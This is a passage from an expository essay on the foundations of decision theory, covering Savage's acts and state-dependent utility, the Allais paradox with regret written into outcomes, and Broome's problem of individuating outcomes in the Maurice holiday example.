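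Redescribed this way, the husband's outcomes are $100 or nothing with his wife alive, and $100 or nothing with his wife dead. With two states, she lives or she dies, these four outcomes make 16 acts. Each outcome can occur in only one state, so only four of the acts are possible, and none of those is constant. Aumann complained that states and outcomes were so entangled that nothing in the story was an outcome in Savage's sense, something whose value does not depend on the state.

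Savage conceded that the difficulty was serious. He described his theory as a framework into which he hoped to fit a large class of decisions, and said that "a certain amount of pushing, pulling, and departure from common sense" might be acceptable, and even advisable, for that purpose. He wrote that he would not mind being hanged if it could be done "without damage to my health or reputation". He expected Aumann to find this grotesque, but thought such language desirable because it let him consider the danger of being hanged within the theory. He could also contemplate, in the case of the operation, that "the lady dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband".

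Imagining impossible acts can help us work out what the husband believes when his real bets don't show it. Suppose he could be sure of having his wife back in good health whatever happened in the operation. The $100 would then be worth the same to him either way, so if he thought the operation had an even chance of success, he would be indifferent between betting on it and betting on the coin. Savage had also argued in 1954 that we may ask people what they would do in a situation without putting them in it. He thought this was a compromise when the theory is meant to describe behaviour, but exactly right when people use the theory to check their own decisions.

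Karni finds it far-fetched that people perform such mental exercises when they make decisions. That is a good objection to the theory as a description of behaviour, but Savage could answer that a standard of consistency may ask for more than people usually do. A more serious difficulty is that the acts are not all impossible in the same way. A recovery after medical death would be a miracle, but there is no contradiction in it. "$100, with his wife dead for good" cannot be the outcome in a state where she lives, however good the husband's imagination. Savage can keep his acts free of contradiction only by describing outcomes so that they never mention the state. (Broome's case against writing regret into outcomes, which comes next, turns on descriptions that do mention such things.)

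A critic who relies on such acts also has no money pump to offer, because no dealer can supply miraculous recoveries.

### Which beliefs the bets can reveal

Keeping sums of money as the outcomes might avoid the need for miracles, since someone can pay the husband $100 on either result of the operation. In *Do bets reveal beliefs*, Baccelli (2015) works out what happens for four versions of the husband. In each version, a dollar is worth one unit of utility to him if his wife lives. The versions differ only in what x dollars are worth to him if she dies. Economists call the utility of an outcome state-dependent when it varies like this.

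| Husband | Utility of x dollars if she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | Different beliefs at different stakes |
| Ascetic | −x | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | Her death has probability zero |
| Downhearted | x/2 | Her death is less likely than he thinks |

Suppose first that the cautious husband thinks the operation has an even chance of success. He can bet on her death, or on her surviving *and* a red ball being drawn from a bag in which one ball in five is red. The second event has a probability of 0.1. For a prize of $100, the second bet is worth 0.1·100 = 10 and the bet on her death 0.5·√100 = 5, so he chooses the second bet. For a prize of $9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on her death. This violates the postulate that the size of the prize should not affect which event he bets on, although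 his beliefs are definite. Baccelli reasonably concludes that this postulate can't be a requirement of rationality and is only a condition under which Savage's way of measuring beliefs works.

The downhearted husband causes more trouble because he violates nothing. If he also thinks the chances are even, an act that pays x dollars if she lives and y if she dies is worth

½·x + ½·(y/2) = ¾·(⅔·x + ⅓·y).

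The factor ¾ doesn't affect the ranking, so he ranks every act exactly as he would if he thought survival twice as likely as death and valued money equally in both cases. Savage's theorem therefore assigns him a probability of ⅔ for her survival, although his true probability is ½.

In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) gives the general form of the problem. If p is the probability function in Savage's theorem and u the utility function, choose any other probabilities q that give every state a positive value. Then

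p(s)·u(x) = q(s)·[ (p(s)/q(s))·u(x) ],

so q, together with the state-dependent utility in square brackets, produces the same ranking of acts. One could even assign the same probabilities to every agent who satisfies Savage's postulates and attribute all their differences to utility. The theorem's unique probabilities are unique only on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state, and preferences among Savage's acts cannot test that assumption.

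This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the husband's bets, since both descriptions give the same predictions. The change also affects the utilities less than the probabilities, because it multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same positive number, which leaves the order of the outcomes and the agent's aversion to risk unchanged. But suppose, as Baccelli does, that the husband is a surgeon and his wife wants his expert opinion before she agrees to the operation. She needs to know his probability, which she can't work out from his bets.

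### Lotteries and decision trees

Other foundations for expected utility also require a rich set of options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, so they need no bets to reveal beliefs, but they require the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes. To measure the utility of "my wife lives", the husband must compare other outcomes with lotteries that no surgeon offers, in which she lives with probability 0.37, 0.9 or 1. Gaifman and Liu observe that a lottery which gives one outcome for certain serves as a constant act.

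The lotteries have one advantage over Savage's acts, which is that they have no states. "She lives, with probability 1" may be causally impossible, but it avoids the contradiction of saying that she lives in the state where she dies.

Peter Hammond's argument, which the economist published in 1988, starts from what an agent does instead of what it prefers. A decision tree has points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides, and an outcome at the end of each branch. Hammond assumed that:

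- the agent has some way of behaving in every finite tree that one can build from the outcomes;
- what it does at any point depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead;
- the lotteries it is willing to end up with depend only on which lotteries the tree makes available, and not on the tree's shape.

Independence follows from these. Suppose the agent chooses A over B when nothing else is on offer. Now suppose this choice is inside a tree where chance first decides, with probability p, whether the agent gets to make it, and gives C otherwise. If the agent reaches the choice, only A and B lie ahead, so it takes A. If the agent instead chooses at the start between "A with probability p, otherwise C" and "B with probability p, otherwise C", the same two lotteries are available, so it must take the first. This is the independence condition for A, B, C and p, and Hammond got it for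 every such combination by considering every tree. If we also assume continuity, expected utility follows.

The requirement to behave somehow in every tree plays the same role in Hammond's argument as the rectangular field does in Savage's. It is harmless when the outcomes are sums of money, since a dealer could build the tree for Gustafsson's million-dollar lotteries with a bag of coloured balls. Buchak's gambler therefore can't reject the tree as impossible, and has to deny one of the other two assumptions. She denies one if she can't bind her later self, because the shape of the tree then affects where she ends up. She denies the other if she keeps to a plan she no longer likes, because she then acts on something besides what lies ahead. An agent whose outcomes record how they came about can instead reject some of the trees Hammond needs as impossible, because "nothing, after refusing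 a sure million" cannot stand at the end of a branch along which nobody offered a million.

### Ranking only what can happen

Suppose we keep the full descriptions of the outcomes and ask the husband to rank only the acts that could be performed. Each of these acts gives him a sum of money with his wife alive in one state and a sum with his wife dead in the other. These acts form a rectangle of their own, because any sum in one state can go with any sum in the other.

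On such a set, one can drop the postulates that compare outcomes across states. If the remaining conditions hold, the husband's preferences can still be represented by adding up one number for each state. For the downhearted husband, the numbers are x/2 if she lives and y/4 if she dies. Peter Wakker and Horst Zank in 1999, and Brian Hill in 2010, proved theorems of this kind for Savage's infinite set of states. Alain Chateauneuf and Wakker showed in 1993 that sums can also represent preferences when the possible acts form many kinds of irregular region instead of a rectangle, provided that the outcomes vary continuously and the region has no awkward gaps.

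These theorems don't identify the husband's probabilities. Each number combines how likely he thinks a state is with how much he wants the outcome there, and his preferences give no way to separate the two. Baccelli rightly regards this as abandoning the attempt to identify beliefs. Much of the sure-thing principle survives, however, because an outcome that two acts share still adds the same amount to both sums. A critic who faults a risk-averse agent for violating that principle may therefore not need to appeal to impossible acts.

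Gaifman and Liu use context-dependent utilities and keep the probabilities by retaining two constant acts. One gives the status quo, with a utility of 0, and the other gives a prize, with a utility of 1. Suppose Savage's cook thinks the sixth egg has a 0.8 probability of being good. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet without asking him to imagine one made with a rotten egg, we can use an act that gives the omelet if the egg is good and the status quo if it is rotten. If he is indifferent between this act and a 0.6 chance of the prize, the omelet has a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 when the egg is good.

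One drawback is that the method assigns utility to an outcome in an event, so two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities may differ in value. Another is that the utilities cover only acts with finitely many outcomes, a limit Gaifman and Liu accept because, they argue, people choose among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. The method also offers little help with Aumann's case. If the two constant acts pay the downhearted husband $100 and nothing, his probability for his wife's survival still comes out as ⅔, because the method treats the difference in utility between those two outcomes as the same in both states. *State-Dependent Utilities* makes the related point that two equivalent representations of the same preferences can treat different acts as constant.

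Gaifman and Liu's later system also reduces the number of events. Savage assumed that the union of any infinite sequence of events is an event. Together with his other postulates, this forces the agent to consider uncountably many events. Gaifman and Liu prove that the probabilities are still unique without this assumption, and that a countable collection of events can be enough. However, they lose the guarantee that every event can be divided in exactly any proportion. For example, no event defined by finitely many tosses of a fair coin has a probability of exactly one third, though an event containing 341 of the 1,024 sequences of ten tosses comes close. The agent also still has to rank infinitely many acts, including many pasted ones.

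### Asking about imaginary choices

Another repair keeps the imaginary options but tries to remove the contradictions. Karni does this by constructing states from actions and outcomes, so that each state specifies what the outcome of every available action would be. The sick woman can have the operation or not, and with either action she lives or dies, which makes four states. If her husband is sure that she will die without the operation, two states remain, one in which the operation would save her and one in which she would die either way.

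The constant act "she lives" now means an imaginary treatment that always works, even where the operation would have failed. This is much easier to accept than imagining that she is well in a state where she has died. Karni then has the husband imagine that she receives this treatment while he bets on whether the operation would have succeeded. If he thinks the operation had an even chance of success, he will be indifferent between that bet and a bet on the coin.

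Nobody could settle the bet, though, because nobody performs the operation. Karni acknowledges that the method relies on what people say about hypothetical choices, whereas economists usually infer attitudes from actual choices. The method also doesn't reduce the number of acts. Three actions that could each have any of four outcomes give 64 states, and there are 4⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, acts that assign one of the outcomes to each state.

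Karni and David Schmeidler had earlier used lotteries in which chance decides both the state and the prize. The husband imagines that a fair coin determines whether his wife lives, and judges an extra $50 if she lives to be as good as an extra $100 if she dies. The coin fixes the probabilities, so a dollar must be worth half as much to him after her death. Suppose he makes the same trade in bets on the real operation, and let p be his probability that she survives it. Then p·50 = (1 − p)·½·100, so p = ½.

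These lotteries are free of contradiction, but they require the husband to set aside his own beliefs and use the coin's probabilities instead. Comparing two lotteries that give his wife different chances of survival is even stranger, because he never faces such a choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices, as this one does. Still, this method can establish that the devastated husband wouldn't care about money after his wife's death, but not how probable he thinks her death is, or even whether he has ruled it out.

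Duncan Luce and David Krantz proposed another approach in 1971, in which an act can be conditional, with outcomes only in the states of some event. "$100, if she dies" assigns no outcome to the states in which she lives, so no outcome has to appear where it can't occur. The value of a whole act is the average of the values of its conditional parts, weighted by their probabilities. If the husband values the part where she lives at 100, the part where she dies at 20 and the whole act at 60, his probability that she survives must be ½.

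To get these numbers, he has to compare acts conditional on different events, as if he could decide whether she lives. Dreze and Rustichini (1995), in *Moral Hazard and Conditional Preferences*, describe the theory as one that allows agents to choose which event will occur, and treat it as a special case of decision theory with moral hazard, in which agents can influence events. An archer, for example, can miss a target on purpose, so a bet against himself reveals more about his incentives than about his skill. For agents like him, Dreze and Rustichini (2000) prove a theorem that gives a set of probabilities rather than a unique one. The husband cannot influence the operation, so his comparison can only express which of two pieces of news he would rather receive, which is the kind of comparison Richard Jeffrey built a theory on.

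## The Allais choice with regret written into the outcomes

In May 1952 Savage presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris, where Maurice Allais asked him over lunch to choose between some gambles. Savage's answers violated his own sure-thing principle, and he later decided that one of them was a mistake (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, 2020). Some philosophers would let him keep both answers and redescribe the outcomes, so that "nothing" and "nothing, having given up a certain prize" are different outcomes. This makes the answers fit expected utility theory, but the field then includes acts that seem impossible to perform.

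### Savage's answers and his second thoughts

Allais stated only the prizes and their probabilities. When Savage thought the problem over, he imagined a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 (1%) | Tickets 2–11 (10%) | Tickets 12–100 (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

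These are the choices that Buchak's gambler faced, with the prizes halved. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. If we cover the last column, Gamble 1 looks the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 the same as Gamble 4. The sure-thing principle therefore lets him choose Gambles 1 and 3, or Gambles 2 and 4, but not 1 and 4.

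Allais thought choosing 1 and 4 was reasonable. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, distinguish two explanations he gave. One is that a certain fortune is worth keeping if the alternative carries even a small risk of getting nothing. The other is that an extra 1 per cent chance of nothing matters more when it raises the total chance from 0 to 1 per cent, as in Gamble 2, than from 89 to 90 per cent, as in Gamble 4. Allais concluded that the axiom was wrong, and did not suggest describing the outcomes differently.

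Savage reasoned that if any ticket from 12 to 100 came up, it wouldn't matter which gamble he chose. If one of the first eleven came up, both decisions depended on whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. He found that he would keep the gift, and concluded that he should prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answers.

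To explain how a preference could be an error, Savage described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the same psychological mechanism affects the Allais choice, because a difference looks smaller beside larger numbers. A 90 per cent chance of nothing seems hardly worse than an 89 per cent chance, but a 1 per cent chance seems much worse than none. They add that Savage never explains why one of these comparisons is right and the other wrong.

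Dietrich and colleagues also find that Savage's reasoning gives him a new preference for Gamble 3 over Gamble 4 but doesn't remove the old one, which has to fade by itself. In someone else, the new preference might fade instead. They conclude that Savage's reasoning is coherent but doesn't entitle economists to treat other people's choices of this kind as errors.

Savage also assumed that ticket 1 gives him the same outcome whether he holds Gamble 2 or Gamble 4, but someone who minds having turned down a certain fortune would disagree.

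### Two kinds of nothing

Suppose such a person assigns these utilities, where "nothing with regret" is short for "nothing, having given up a certain prize".

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing with regret | −2 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| $500,000 | 1 |
| $2.5 million | 1.2 |

Only Gamble 2 can leave her with regret, because only there is the alternative a certain prize. The expected utilities are

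Gamble 1: 1

Gamble 2: 0.01·(−2) + 0.10·1.2 + 0.89·1 = 0.99

Gamble 3: 0.11·1 = 0.11

Gamble 4: 0.10·1.2 = 0.12.

She maximises expected utility by choosing Gambles 1 and 4, as Savage did at first. The sure-thing principle no longer forbids this, because Gambles 2 and 4 now have different outcomes on ticket 1.

The more she values the larger prize, the more regret is needed to explain her choices. If the prize has utility t and regret lowers her utility by r units, she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 when t is above 1.1, and Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 when r is above 10t − 11. If t is 1.2, r only has to be above 1. But if $2.5 million is worth twice as much to her as $500,000, r must be above 9, so the regret must be more than nine times as bad as missing $500,000. The explanation is therefore much more believable for someone who values $2.5 million only slightly more than $500,000.

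In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this way of relabelling the outcomes without endorsing it, and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky worried that unlimited relabelling leaves the theory empty. Philosophers have proposed rules for when two outcomes may count as different. Broome's difficulty arises even if this relabelling is legitimate.

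### The acts that regret adds to the field

With three groups of tickets and four outcomes, Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank 4·4·4 = 64 acts. One of them gives "nothing with regret" on every ticket, which is foolish but possible, since she could swap a certain $500,000 for a worthless ticket. Savage ranks outcomes by comparing constant acts, so the agent must also compare this act with one that gives plain "nothing" on every ticket. These two acts can never be on the same menu, because ending up with nothing involves regret if the menu includes a certain prize and doesn't otherwise.

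Connecting the two Allais choices with the sure-thing principle requires something stranger. We start from her preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and replace the $500,000 that both gambles give on tickets 12 to 100 with plain "nothing". This turns Gamble 1 into Gamble 3, but it doesn't turn Gamble 2 into Gamble 4.

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
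| Altered Gamble 4 | Nothing with regret | $2.5 million | Nothing |

The principle requires her to prefer Gamble 3 to the altered gamble, and she does, since its expected utility is 0.11 and the altered gamble's is 0.10. But neither gamble guarantees a prize, so choosing between them can't involve giving up a certain one. The altered gamble's outcomes are also inconsistent, because the outcome on ticket 1 implies that there was a certain prize to give up and the outcome on tickets 12 to 100 implies that there wasn't. Of the 64 acts, 18 combine these two kinds of nothing.

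The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such acts nonsensical because their descriptions are contradictory. It cites chapter 5 of Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) on this problem. In his 1990 paper, Broome says that the gambles required by the standard theories "may be causally impossible", as in his example of a coin toss that decides the weather. The altered gamble is worse because it is logically impossible, at least when the agent makes a single choice before the draw.

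In that paper, Broome says that an agent who cares about such things would have to imagine being offered the impossible gambles. He does not infer that the standard theories are false or that she is irrational, but he counts it as an attraction of Richard Jeffrey's theory that it doesn't need these gambles. Jeffrey's theory uses fewer preferences as data, so it determines utilities and probabilities less exactly.

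Broome was defending expected utility theory in this period. *A mistaken argument against the expected utility theory of rationality* (Broome 1985) identifies a mathematical error in one of Allais's arguments. *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, argues that the relation "better than" satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, both for each person and in general. So he seems to have seen the impossible gambles as a problem for some foundations of the theory, not as a reason to abandon it.

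### What she could actually choose

Savage's theorem covers only agents who rank every act in the field, so it doesn't apply to her if she has no opinion about the altered gamble. Her defenders then can't use it to prove that she maximises expected utility. But her critics can't call her irrational on these grounds either, because her two choices no longer violate the sure-thing principle, and failing to rank a contradictory act is hardly a fault.

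Nor is the figure of −2 arbitrary, since possible choices can reveal it. On menus without a certain prize, she is indifferent between a 12 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, so the larger prize has a utility of 1.2. On a menu with a certain $500,000, she is indifferent between taking it and taking a fifteen-in-sixteen chance of $2.5 million. If x is the utility of losing, then

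1 = (15/16)·1.2 + (1/16)·x,

so x = −2. She never compares the two kinds of nothing directly. The prizes connect them, provided that each prize is worth the same to her on both kinds of menu.

Her redescribed preferences can also fail a test. Suppose she has already turned down a certain $500,000 and must now choose between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Losing either gamble now brings regret, so the expected utilities are −1.67 and −1.68, and she should take the 11 per cent chance. This reverses her preference between Gambles 3 and 4, although the amounts and probabilities are the same. The sure-thing principle requires the reversal, because this choice differs from the one between Gambles 1 and 2 only in replacing the $500,000 outcome they share with "nothing with regret". If she takes the 10 per cent chance instead, then either she violates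 the principle or this kind of regret doesn't explain her first two choices.

An essay on the website Read the Sequences argues that anyone with Allais's preferences will reverse them partway through a gamble and become a money pump. Suppose someone with these preferences holds Gamble 4, and a dealer will first announce whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, he will offer her $500,000 for the gamble. She knows she would accept, because the certain prize has a utility of 1 and refusing it has an expected utility of (10/11)·1.2 − (1/11)·2 ≈ 0.91. Before the announcement, the gamble is therefore worth 0.11 to her with the offer in place and 0.12 without it, so she will pay a small fee to prevent the offer.

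If she cared only about money, this would be the same loss as in Gustafsson's pump against people who violate independence. But if she refuses and ticket 1 wins, she gets nothing after giving up a certain $500,000, which she would regret, so refusing is worth only 0.10 to her. She pays to avoid that regret, much as Sarver's diner would pay to have the chicken taken off the menu. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about, so by his definition she has not paid for something she could have had for free.

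If she plans to refuse the dealer's offer, she gets nothing with regret on ticket 1, $2.5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and nothing without regret on the others, where he never makes the offer. These are exactly the outcomes of the altered gamble. That act was contradictory as a single choice before the draw, but it is possible as a plan if the offer comes halfway through, so we can use it with the sure-thing principle to connect the two Allais choices. This weakens Broome's difficulty considerably. However, the same method can't put the two constant acts on one menu. To give her regret on every ticket, the dealer would have to make the offer whichever ticket won, and then the $500,000 would be a certain prize from the start.

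### Ranking acts that cannot happen

She might also rank the impossible acts anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher James Dreier argues in a 1996 paper that needing preferences over nonsensical acts is not such an important issue. Savage told Aumann that he could contemplate being hanged without damage to his health, and a person can probably imagine a coin that controls the weather. It is less clear what she should imagine when asked to regret giving up a prize that was never available.

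The answer depends on whether she minds a painful feeling or the fact of having given up a certain fortune. Someone could cause the feeling without offering her a certain prize, for example by telling her falsely, after she has lost, that she could have had $500,000 just by asking. An act that gives her this feeling in any chosen state is therefore possible, though hard to arrange. But if she minds the fact, a lie can't produce the outcome.

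We could test whether only the feeling matters to her by offering her a pill that removes it. With the pill, losing adds no extra disutility, and Gamble 2 has an expected utility of 0.10·1.2 + 0.89·1 = 1.01. If only the feeling matters, she should take the pill and choose Gamble 2. If she still prefers Gamble 1, she minds something besides the feeling, which neither a lie nor a pill could change.

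A better reply lets her leave the impossible acts unranked, so she doesn't have to imagine them. According to the Encyclopedia, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in holding that a rational person's preferences may have gaps, as long as one could fill them without violating any condition of rationality. Her four utilities and the ticket probabilities give an expected utility for all 64 acts, including the 18 that combine the two kinds of nothing. Ranking the acts by expected utility satisfies the sure-thing principle and agrees with her Allais choices. Her preferences can therefore meet this standard despite the gaps. But we would be filling the gaps for her, so the completed ranking is not further evidence of what she prefers.

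### Putting variance into the outcomes

An agent who dislikes variance might try the same defence. Baccelli and Mongin mention that the philosopher Paul Weirich thinks a proper theory of attitudes to risk should include a gamble's risk in the description of its outcomes. They note that he is not trying to protect the axioms from counterexamples, but his proposal has consequences for them.

Take the investor with λ = 0.2 who refused a free ticket that pays £10 with probability 0.1. The ticket has a variance of 9. Suppose the utility of "£x from an act with variance v" is x − 0.2·v. Winning then has a utility of 8.2 and losing has a utility of −1.8, so the expected utility of the ticket is

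0.1·8.2 + 0.9·(−1.8) = −0.8,

the same as her original score. The same calculation works for any act, because subtracting a fixed amount from every outcome subtracts it from the average. So variance can go into the outcomes, and the investor who seemed to reject expected utility theory now follows its formula.

Labelling outcomes with variance removes much more of the field of acts than labelling them with regret did. Suppose a fair coin decides between two payoffs, each of which is £0 or £10. The variance is 25 if the payoffs differ and 0 if they don't. Pairing each sum with each variance gives four outcomes, and with two states these make 16 acts. Only four of those are possible: £0 for certain, £10 for certain, and a £10 bet on either side of the coin. An act that gives "£10 from an act with variance 25" on both heads and tails is contradictory, because an act that always pays £10 has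 zero variance. Offering the agent something halfway through wouldn't help, because the variance label depends on the act's own payoffs.

The sure-thing principle also rules out almost no patterns of choice. When two acts share a payoff in some state, changing that payoff usually changes the variance of both acts, and so changes the label on every outcome. Under the principle, a choice between the original acts then no longer constrains the choice between the new ones. If her outcomes recorded the standard deviation, the market trader who switched to ice cream when the council promised £500 for snow would not violate the principle, but almost any other pattern of choices would also be allowed.

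The investor may also not care about what the label describes. Once she has won the £10, the risk is over, and it is not obvious that she is worse off than someone who was given £10. Someone who disapproves of gambling or hates waiting for results might say the investor is worse off. Buchak's gambler would disagree, since she does not want low risk in addition to money, and a fund manager who uses variance to compare portfolios probably would too. For them, the label would only restate how they choose and make it look like something they want.

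### What the theories of regret and disappointment predict

Baccelli and Mongin object that the regret redescription is incomplete. If the agent chooses Gamble 1 and one of tickets 2 to 11 wins, she gets $500,000 but could have had $2.5 million, and she may regret that too. If this regret lowers her utility by m units, the expected utility of Gamble 1 is 1 − 0.10·m, so she prefers it to Gamble 2 only if m is below 0.1, which is far less than the 2 units by which the other regret reduces it. Whether the redescription explains her choices therefore depends on the strength of both regrets, and relabelling a single outcome accounts for only one of them.

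They propose testing the redescription against decision theorists' existing theories of these emotions. They call this a theoretical expansion, and it leads to a dilemma.

In theories of regret, the agent compares what the gambles pay in the same state. On ticket 1, Gamble 2 pays nothing where Gamble 1 would have paid $500,000, and Gamble 4 pays nothing where Gamble 3 would have paid $500,000, so the regret is the same in both choices. On tickets 2 to 11, an agent who chose Gamble 1 or Gamble 3 falls short of the larger prize by the same amount, and on the remaining tickets she has nothing to regret.

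Minimax regret therefore treats the two decisions alike. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for the three amounts of money, the largest regret is 0.2 for Gambles 1 and 3 and 1 for Gambles 2 and 4, so she chooses 1 and 3. Squaring the differences and weighting them by probability, as in the examples of regret theory, also favours Gambles 1 and 3, by 0.010 to 0.004. These choices satisfy the sure-thing principle, but regret was meant to explain why people choose Gambles 1 and 4. Loomes and Sugden's theory can explain that pattern if each gamble has its own separate draw, but then Savage's table, in which the gambles share tickets, no longer describes the decision.

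Disappointment compares the result of a gamble with what the same gamble would have given in other states. In economist David Bell's 1988 model, disappointment depends on how far the result falls below the gamble's expected value. Gamble 2 has an expected value of $695,000 and Gamble 4 only $250,000, so getting nothing is more disappointing after Gamble 2.

Baccelli and Mongin say that a cautious agent who looks only at the worst result of each gamble will choose Gambles 1 and 4. That doesn't seem right. The worst result of Gamble 3 is getting nothing when the expected value was $55,000, which is less disappointing than the worst result of Gamble 4, so this agent would choose Gamble 3.

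But their conclusion holds if she takes averages. Suppose her loss from disappointment is three-quarters of the amount by which her utility falls short of its expected value.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Average shortfall | Value after disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gamble 2 | 1.01 | 0.0190 | 0.996 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.0979 | 0.037 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.12 | 0.1080 | 0.039 |

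She now chooses Gambles 1 and 4, but she violates the sure-thing principle, because the prize on tickets 12 to 100 affects what she expects and therefore how disappointing ticket 1 is. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the expanded theory can keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. One could also put the disappointment into the outcomes, but an act cannot fall below its own expected value in every state, just as a constant act cannot have a variance of 25.

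The agent who assigns −2 to "nothing, having given up a certain prize" avoids the dilemma because she reacts to whether a certain prize was among her options, a reaction that neither theory describes. Baccelli and Mongin would say that her redescription saves the sure-thing principle only trivially, because the principle then implies nothing about her two choices. They want a redescription under which the principle and her preference for Gamble 1 would together imply choosing Gamble 4. That is a reasonable demand on an explanation of her choices, but it is too strong for a defence against the charge of inconsistency, which only has to show that her preferences are compatible.

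The choice of Gambles 1 and 4 doesn't by itself settle whether people actually feel this way. Mongin (2019) describes a short series of papers from the 1970s, inspired by Allais, in which researchers devised ways to find out why their subjects chose as they did and claimed to draw conclusions about rationality from those reasons. He recommends that decision theorists consider using the approach again. They could, for instance, ask people who have just turned down a guaranteed $500,000 to choose between the 11 per cent and 10 per cent chances.

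## Maurice's holiday and the limits on dividing outcomes

Dividing "nothing" into two outcomes made the Allais choices consistent with the sure-thing principle. The same method can make seemingly cyclic preferences satisfy transitivity. This is more worrying, because transitivity is the axiom that the fewest decision theorists are willing to give up. In the early 1990s, Broome used an example about a holiday to ask where such divisions would end.

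### Three trips and four outcomes

Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't consider it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he thinks of that choice as cultured. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) remarks that it is not easy to call him irrational once he has explained himself.

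If there are only three outcomes, Maurice's preferences form a cycle. If staying at home after refusing Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing the mountains, his preferences form an ordinary ranking. From best to worst, the ranking is staying at home after refusing Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home after refusing the mountains.

Prices show what the division does. Suppose Maurice would pay up to £20 to stay at home instead of visiting Rome, £30 to visit Rome instead of mountaineering, and £10 to go mountaineering instead of staying at home. If each option had one value in money, the differences would have to cancel:

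(H − R) + (R − M) + (M − H) = 0.

Maurice's add up to £60. Now let H₁ be the value of staying at home after refusing Rome, and H₂ its value after refusing the mountains. The sum becomes

(H₁ − R) + (R − M) + (M − H₂) = H₁ − H₂,

so the £60 is what he would pay not to be a coward.

The problem is that a second value for "home" could account for any other sum just as well. Filipović describes an investor called Herb, who only wants a good return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Dividing "Fiat" into two outcomes removes his cycle as easily as dividing "home" removed Maurice's.

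If we may divide outcomes however we like, transitivity rules out no set of choices between pairs. This is the emptiness problem. We can label each option with the alternative the agent would be refusing, so that three options give six outcomes, each belonging to only one pair. We can then assign a utility of 1 to the outcome the agent picks from each pair and 0 to the other. These utilities fit any choices the agent makes, and preferences that follow them can't form a cycle.

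### Broome's two remedies

Broome offered two ways to restore the axiom's force. His principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His rational requirement of indifference allows any division, but requires a person to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in such a way.

Suppose refusing the mountains is not cowardly, and no other difference would justify a preference. Under the principle of individuation, "home" is then one outcome, and Maurice's preferences remain cyclic. Under the requirement of indifference, "home" is two outcomes, but he must value them equally. He can't do this and satisfy transitivity, because he ranks one above Rome and the other below mountaineering. If staying at home really would be cowardly, Broome thinks this makes it a worse outcome, so Maurice's preferences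 can be transitive under either approach.

Someone still has to decide which differences justify a preference. Filipović makes this harder by changing Maurice's reason. If Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down the chance to climb one. If feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of one pairing of shares should not count too. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that ignores something he minds.

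Baccelli and Mongin trace part of the difficulty to two senses of "rational". A preference is rational in the thin sense if it fits with the person's other preferences, given what she wants and believes. The thick sense requires the wants themselves to be justifiable. Broome's principle seems to exclude very little on the thin reading, since Herb's preferences fit together once we divide "Fiat". It excludes more on the thick reading, but applying it then requires us to judge what people want.

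Broome used this result against a view named after David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. In Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), a Humean believes that no single preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean also believes that some sets of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity, while an extreme Humean places no such limits on sets of preferences.

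A moderate Humean can't accept either remedy, because both imply that some preferences are irrational on their own. Without a remedy, Broome argued, transitivity places no limit on what she may choose, so she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

A natural reply for the moderate Humean is that transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences after the division. He prefers H₁ to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to H₂, so he must also prefer H₁ to mountaineering and both H₁ and Rome to H₂. If he didn't, he would be irrational by her standard.

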